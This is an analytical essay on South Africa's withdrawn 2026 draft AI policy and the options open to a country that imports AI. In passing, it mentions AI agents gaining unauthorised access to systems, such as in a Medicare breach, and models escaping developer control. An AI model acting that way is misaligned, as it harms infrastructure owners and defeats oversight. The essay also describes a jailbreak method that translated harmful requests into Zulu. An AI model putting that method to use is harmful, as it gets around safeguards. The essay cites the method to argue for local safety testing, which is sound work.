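On 10 April 2026 South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, and invited public comment. The department called the draft a "work-in-progress" and said it had deliberately left some of the wording open-ended. Because the document was a policy rather than a law, it would not have bound anyone outside government even if the Cabinet had adopted it.

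The draft doesn't mention superintelligence. It comes closest in a short passage on "highly capable AI foundation models", which are general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It says some of these models present "unpredictable risks" and need different regulatory thresholds, but it doesn't propose any thresholds or specify who should set them. The passage is easy to miss because it appears among proposals for research centres and start-ups, not in the section on safety.

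The safety section deals mainly with familiar harms, such as tampering with AI systems, biased decisions, deepfakes and products that manipulate children. Its most specific instructions to government are to do regular scenario planning and to assess the impact of new regulation.

The draft is stronger on human control. Under the draft, critical systems should have "built-in safety brakes" and stay under human control at all times. Its high-risk uses include water systems, energy grids and emergency responses.

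But the drafters also list reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of oversight. People score the model's answers during this training, which happens before the product is sold, usually abroad. It gives the staff of a South African power station no way to stop the system.

The draft proposed seven new bodies:

- a National AI Commission to coordinate policy;
- an AI Ethics Board;
- an AI Regulatory Authority to audit systems and issue certificates;
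- an AI Ombudsperson to hear complaints about automated decisions;
- an AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people when liability is unclear;
- a National AI Safety Institute to develop guidelines with similar institutes abroad;
- an "AI-Powered Monitoring Centre" to make public services more efficient.

Their roles overlapped. A separate passage gave certification to "an independent oversight body", and another called the regulator a council instead of an authority. The draft didn't specify a budget or staff numbers for any of the seven, and it didn't give the safety institute a right to examine a developer's model.

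### A list that matches Microsoft's

The draft's six "key principles of responsible AI" are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft teaches the same six in the same words and order, and says it adopted its principles in 2018.

The drafters almost certainly took the list from Microsoft or from someone who had copied it, because even if two groups had independently chosen the same six phrases, they could have arranged them in 720 ways. The draft's references include a 2024 submission from Microsoft's South African branch, but the drafters don't credit the company for the principles, and nothing in the draft shows that the principles came from that submission.

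Microsoft wrote these principles for itself, though they are sensible and governments often borrow such wording. Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* explains "reliability and safety" as developing systems in line with their design ideas, values and principles so that they avoid creating harm. A company can set itself that goal, but a government that imports the company's products has to decide what the company owes the country's citizens and how anyone would check.

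### Six questions for the draft

The six questions from the opening section show how much of that work remained.

| Question | What the draft offers | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Stricter rules for high-risk uses; separate thresholds for some foundation models | The thresholds and who sets them |
| Which harms, and how much risk? | AI should not harm "individuals, society, or the environment" | Any acceptable level of risk |
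| Who must act? | Developers and organisations that deploy AI, with a named accountable official or entity | How they share responsibility, and how to reach a developer abroad |
| What must they do? | Explain decisions, notify people affected, test for bias, assess effects on human rights, keep people in control | How much explanation is "sufficient", and when a person must step in |
| What would prove it? | Audits and independent certification | The tests and the pass marks |
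| What happens if they fail? | Complaints to the ombudsperson and compensation from the fund | Any penalty |

The fourth question has the fullest answer, and the last has almost no answer for the company at fault. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a law firm briefing, raises similar points and two further questions: whether companies could contract out of liability, and whether they would be liable even when they had taken care.

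The department could fairly say that detailed rules were supposed to come later, but its timetable had called for a final policy and draft rules on "unacceptable risks" in the 2025/26 financial year, which ended ten days before the draft policy appeared.

### Why the minister withdrew it

The news outlet News24 discovered that several academic sources in the draft's reference list didn't exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. In a statement reported in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), by the government news agency SAnews, he said internal questioning had confirmed the finding and that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy".

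TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* reports that at least six of the 67 references (9%) were false, while DLA Piper puts the share at 10% or more. Both consider an AI tool the likely source. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* reports that in late May Malatsi admitted to members of parliament a "massive oversight" and a lack of disclosure about the use of AI in compiling the references. The department suspended two officials pending an investigation.

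The government announced on 5 June that Cabinet had approved withdrawing the draft AI policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that a notice dated 12 June then formally withdrew the draft "in its entirety".

The department had a principle of human oversight, but the check that would have caught the false references either didn't happen or didn't work. The department had the expertise to do it, and at ten minutes each, one person could have checked all 67 references in about 11 hours. The false references don't prove that the proposals were bad, and Malatsi told the committee that much of the content had met no serious challenge.

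### What has replaced it

South Africa had not published a new version of its AI policy by early December 2026. Malatsi appointed a seven-member panel to advise on it, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand. In May, officials expected to take the new version to the Cabinet in November. By late October, the drafting team had until 30 November to give the minister a text, and the Cabinet date had been pushed back to March 2027. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, reports that the public will not see the text until the Cabinet approves it for comment.

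Officials have described the redraft as deliberately light-touch. It will give national guidelines, and each sector will write its own AI strategy. That may suit banks and hospitals, which already have regulators who know them, but it is a poor fit for general-purpose agents. One agent could break into a bank, a hospital and a water utility in the same night, and each regulator would have only the evidence from its own sector.

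The seven bodies will probably not survive. Head Topics' *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs* paraphrases Rosman as saying the department itself had recognised that they were "not particularly feasible". His panel favoured a new body only where no existing one could take on a function. Khusela Diko, who chairs parliament's communications committee, also prefers to strengthen existing regulators, such as those for telecommunications, data protection and competition.

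None of the regulators Diko named is set up to test AI models, so by Rosman's rule somebody still needs to do it. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state laboratory, could host a small team for this, so no new institution is needed.

Two other plans now compete with the redraft. On 17 November a parliamentary researcher, Khanyisani Xulu, proposed an AI Act with a forum of existing regulators. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* notes that the proposal isn't the committee's agreed position. Three days later, at the end of a week in Silicon Valley, President Cyril Ramaphosa ordered a national AI action plan within 90 days, by about 18 February 2027.

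According to *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days*, President Ramaphosa's plan has four priorities: public services, infrastructure investment, local capability, and risks such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Ramaphosa also wrote that advanced AI needs "effective safeguards, independent evaluation and appropriate governance". ITWeb's *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan* says it is unclear how the plan will fit with the government's other work.

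### Seven options for an importing country

A government in this position has at least seven tools. The staff numbers below are rough guesses for a country of South Africa's size.

| Option | Staff needed | Main risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in public contracts | 5 to 10 in a central office | AI that companies and individuals buy for themselves |
| Duties on those who deploy AI | 20 to 50 more at existing regulators | Harm from a model that nobody in the country deployed |
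| Market-access rules | 10 to 20, mostly lawyers and engineers | Unreleased models abroad, and models anyone can download |
| Recognition of foreign tests | 3 to 5 | Faults the foreign tests missed, especially in local languages |
| Incident reporting | About 5, with someone always on call | Harm before the first report, and incidents nobody notices |
| Compensation fund | 30 or more to assess claims | All of them, since a fund pays only after the harm |
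| Joint action | 3 to 5 | Anything that happens before governments agree |

A country can use public contracts to set conditions on the AI its government buys, as Canada has done since 2020. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must rate the impact of an automated decision system on a four-level scale before using it. If the department buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to access and test it. A South African hospital could ask for the same right, and for notice before the supplier changes the underlying model.

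The government has leverage here because it is a large customer and can refuse to sign a contract. Ramaphosa's plan also seeks access to frontier models for universities and start-ups, so officials may soon negotiate with the companies whose conduct they want to influence. An opinion article, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*, warns that many suppliers' terms were written for foreign markets and never tested against local conditions. A standard set of contract clauses would spare each hospital from hiring its own lawyers.

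A country that builds no frontier models can still place duties on the companies that deploy AI. South Africa's data protection law already limits when a company can base a decision with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, only on automated profiling. The Information Regulator enforces the law, and in 2023 it fined the justice department 5 million rand for failing to comply with an order that followed a security breach.

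A government can easily enforce rules on a deployer that has premises and bank accounts in the country. But the deployer can't retrain a foreign model, so the law should require only what a deployer can do. A water utility, for example, can keep a manual way to run its pumps, limit what an AI agent may control, and practise switching the agent off.

**Market access.** A country can win concessions from a foreign developer, as Italy did in 2023. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry made a broader demand, telling platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models, but it dropped the demand two weeks later.

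Italy was enforcing EU law, which covers a very large market. South Africa, by contrast, has about 0.4% of the world economy. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earned the same share of it there, that would be about $80 million a year. The developer would probably pay for a $2 million test to keep that business, but it might leave if the government demanded a redesigned model.

Xulu's proposal could run into this limit. It would require high-impact systems to show how they reached an output and to undergo independent audits. One member of parliament said no other country imposed the level of technical reproducibility in the proposal. A more modest rule would require developers to send South Africa a copy of any incident report they file in California or the EU about a product they sell in South Africa. This would cost developers almost nothing, but the rule would have to deal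 with confidential reports.

Hosting data centres could give a country more leverage. Ramaphosa wants South Africa to use its renewable energy to export computing services. A country that hosts large data centres can require their operators to keep records and cooperate in an emergency, even when the customers are abroad. It would have to set those terms before construction, while investors could still choose another country, so its government would be strongly tempted to leave them out.

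**Foreign tests.** South Africa's medicines regulator relies on assessments by trusted regulators abroad to avoid repeating their work. A few people could do something similar for AI by reading the safety frameworks that California requires and, from 2028, the Illinois audit summaries. They would learn what a developer had tested, but seldom whether the product was safe for a particular use in South Africa.

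Language is the clearest gap. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University used an automatic translator to put 520 harmful requests into several languages. GPT-4 gave harmful help with 53% of them in Zulu, South Africa's most common first language, and about 1% in English. Developers have replaced that model many times, so the figures don't describe current products, but they are still a good reason for a South African team to run such tests. A laboratory in London or Washington might not think of them and would find the results harder to judge.

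**Incident reporting.** South Africa's data protection law requires organisations to report breaches of personal information. Like the Australian scheme, it wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach. A broader reporting duty could cover unauthorised access by an AI agent, regardless of what the agent took.

A foreign developer with no local business could ignore the duty, and even one willing to comply needs to know whom to contact, as OpenAI's misdirected email to Australia showed. Publishing a single contact point, with an on-call officer who can reach every ministry, would need no statute and might save days.

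**Compensation.** The draft modelled its superfund on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which pays people injured in traffic and gets most of its money from a levy on fuel. DLA Piper presumes that taxpayers would pay for the AI version. A levy on AI subscriptions is another possibility. If a million people paid 400 rand a month, a 1% levy would raise 48 million rand a year, enough for 240 awards of 200,000 rand, though claims from one long power cut could use up the whole amount.

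The drafters should avoid copying the road fund's rule that generally replaces the injured person's right to sue the careless driver. An AI fund that did the same would protect foreign developers from South African claims and charge South Africans for it. The AI fund should pay the victim quickly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

**Joint action.** Like South Africa, Kenya builds no frontier models, but it helped found the international network of AI institutes and took part in its joint tests of AI agents. South Africa wasn't a founding member, but it has signed the agreement that sets up the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Nothing obvious prevents it from working with both.

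The G20 may offer the next opportunity. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the British prime minister wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. It would cover human control, incident reports by developers, independent assessment and public benefit. South Africa, a G20 member, could ask that developers report incidents to the country where the victim is. It may have less influence over the early drafts, because President Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite it to the 2026 summit in Miami, and Britain's AI institute is expected to publish proposed technical standards before that meeting.

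Members of the African Union, which adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, could agree on one set of contract clauses and one incident form, so that a developer would face a single request from dozens of governments. This would be much easier than setting up a common regulator, which most members would have to fund from very small budgets.

### Brazil started with one regulator

Brazil has used its existing data protection authority, the ANPD, to restrict how Meta trains AI. In June 2024 Meta began applying a privacy policy that let it train AI on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July the ANPD ordered it to stop or pay 50,000 reais (less than $10,000) a day. Meta could easily have afforded the fine, but it complied. The ANPD lifted the order in late August after Meta agreed to tell users about the training, make it easier to object, and temporarily exclude minors' data.

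The ANPD could do this without an AI law, ethics board or safety institute because a statute already covered the specific practice it objected to. By contrast, South Africa's draft provided for seven institutions but no penalty.

Meta also switched off some of its generative AI tools in Brazil during the dispute. Brazil, with more than 200 million people, could put up with that for a few weeks, but a smaller country whose clinics depended on a product might have given in first. The case was about privacy, and the same powers wouldn't have let the ANPD examine whether a model could escape its developer's control.

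In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed a broader AI bill and sent it to the lower house. The bill would make the ANPD the coordinator of the existing sector regulators, much as Diko and Xulu suggest for South Africa. It would also allow fines of up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation, whereas the South African draft did not specify consequences.

### Is safety from advanced AI a luxury?

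More than 30% of South Africa's workforce is unemployed, and the country has fewer than one doctor for every 1,000 people. The draft's official vision was "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa", which doesn't mention safety. A finance minister could reasonably ask why the state should pay people to think about models it doesn't build and can't stop.

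Delaying a useful tool can also cause deaths. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 100 lives a year in rural clinics and a safety review holds it back for six months. About 50 people would die who could have been saved, so the review would save lives overall only if it prevented more than 50 deaths. In a rich country, the same delay would cause fewer deaths because patients could see a doctor in the meantime. Poorer countries may therefore have good reason to accept a tool that a Swiss regulator would reject.

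People in countries that build no frontier models can be harmed by these systems without having a say in how developers build them. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, but South Africa did not. The incidents of 2026 also showed that an AI agent can harm a country that neither bought nor deployed it. Even Australia, a much richer country than South Africa, learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. South Africa's justice department had let its antivirus licences lapse before it was fined in 2023.

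I would not expect cost to settle the argument, because a small team is cheap.

Twenty specialists at 1.5 million rand each would cost 30 million rand a year, or about half a rand per inhabitant. The specialists are harder to find than the money, and banks and foreign laboratories can pay them far more. Rosman's panel was also short of evidence. He expects AI to destroy a "ridiculous" number of jobs but thinks too little is known for the policy to address this fully.

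A country can adopt measures that would be worth having even if no AI system ever escaped human control. Manual controls for water pumps, tested backups, current security software and a contact point for warnings all protect against ordinary criminals and software faults, and they would also limit the damage from a runaway agent. They are basic precautions for a country whose power and water supplies are already unreliable.

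A national research programme on superintelligence is harder to defend. One or two people could follow the subject through the international network instead. The complaint about having no say is a strong argument for seats in the bodies that write the rules, but it does little to justify a separate South African licence for frontier models, which developers could avoid by leaving the country.
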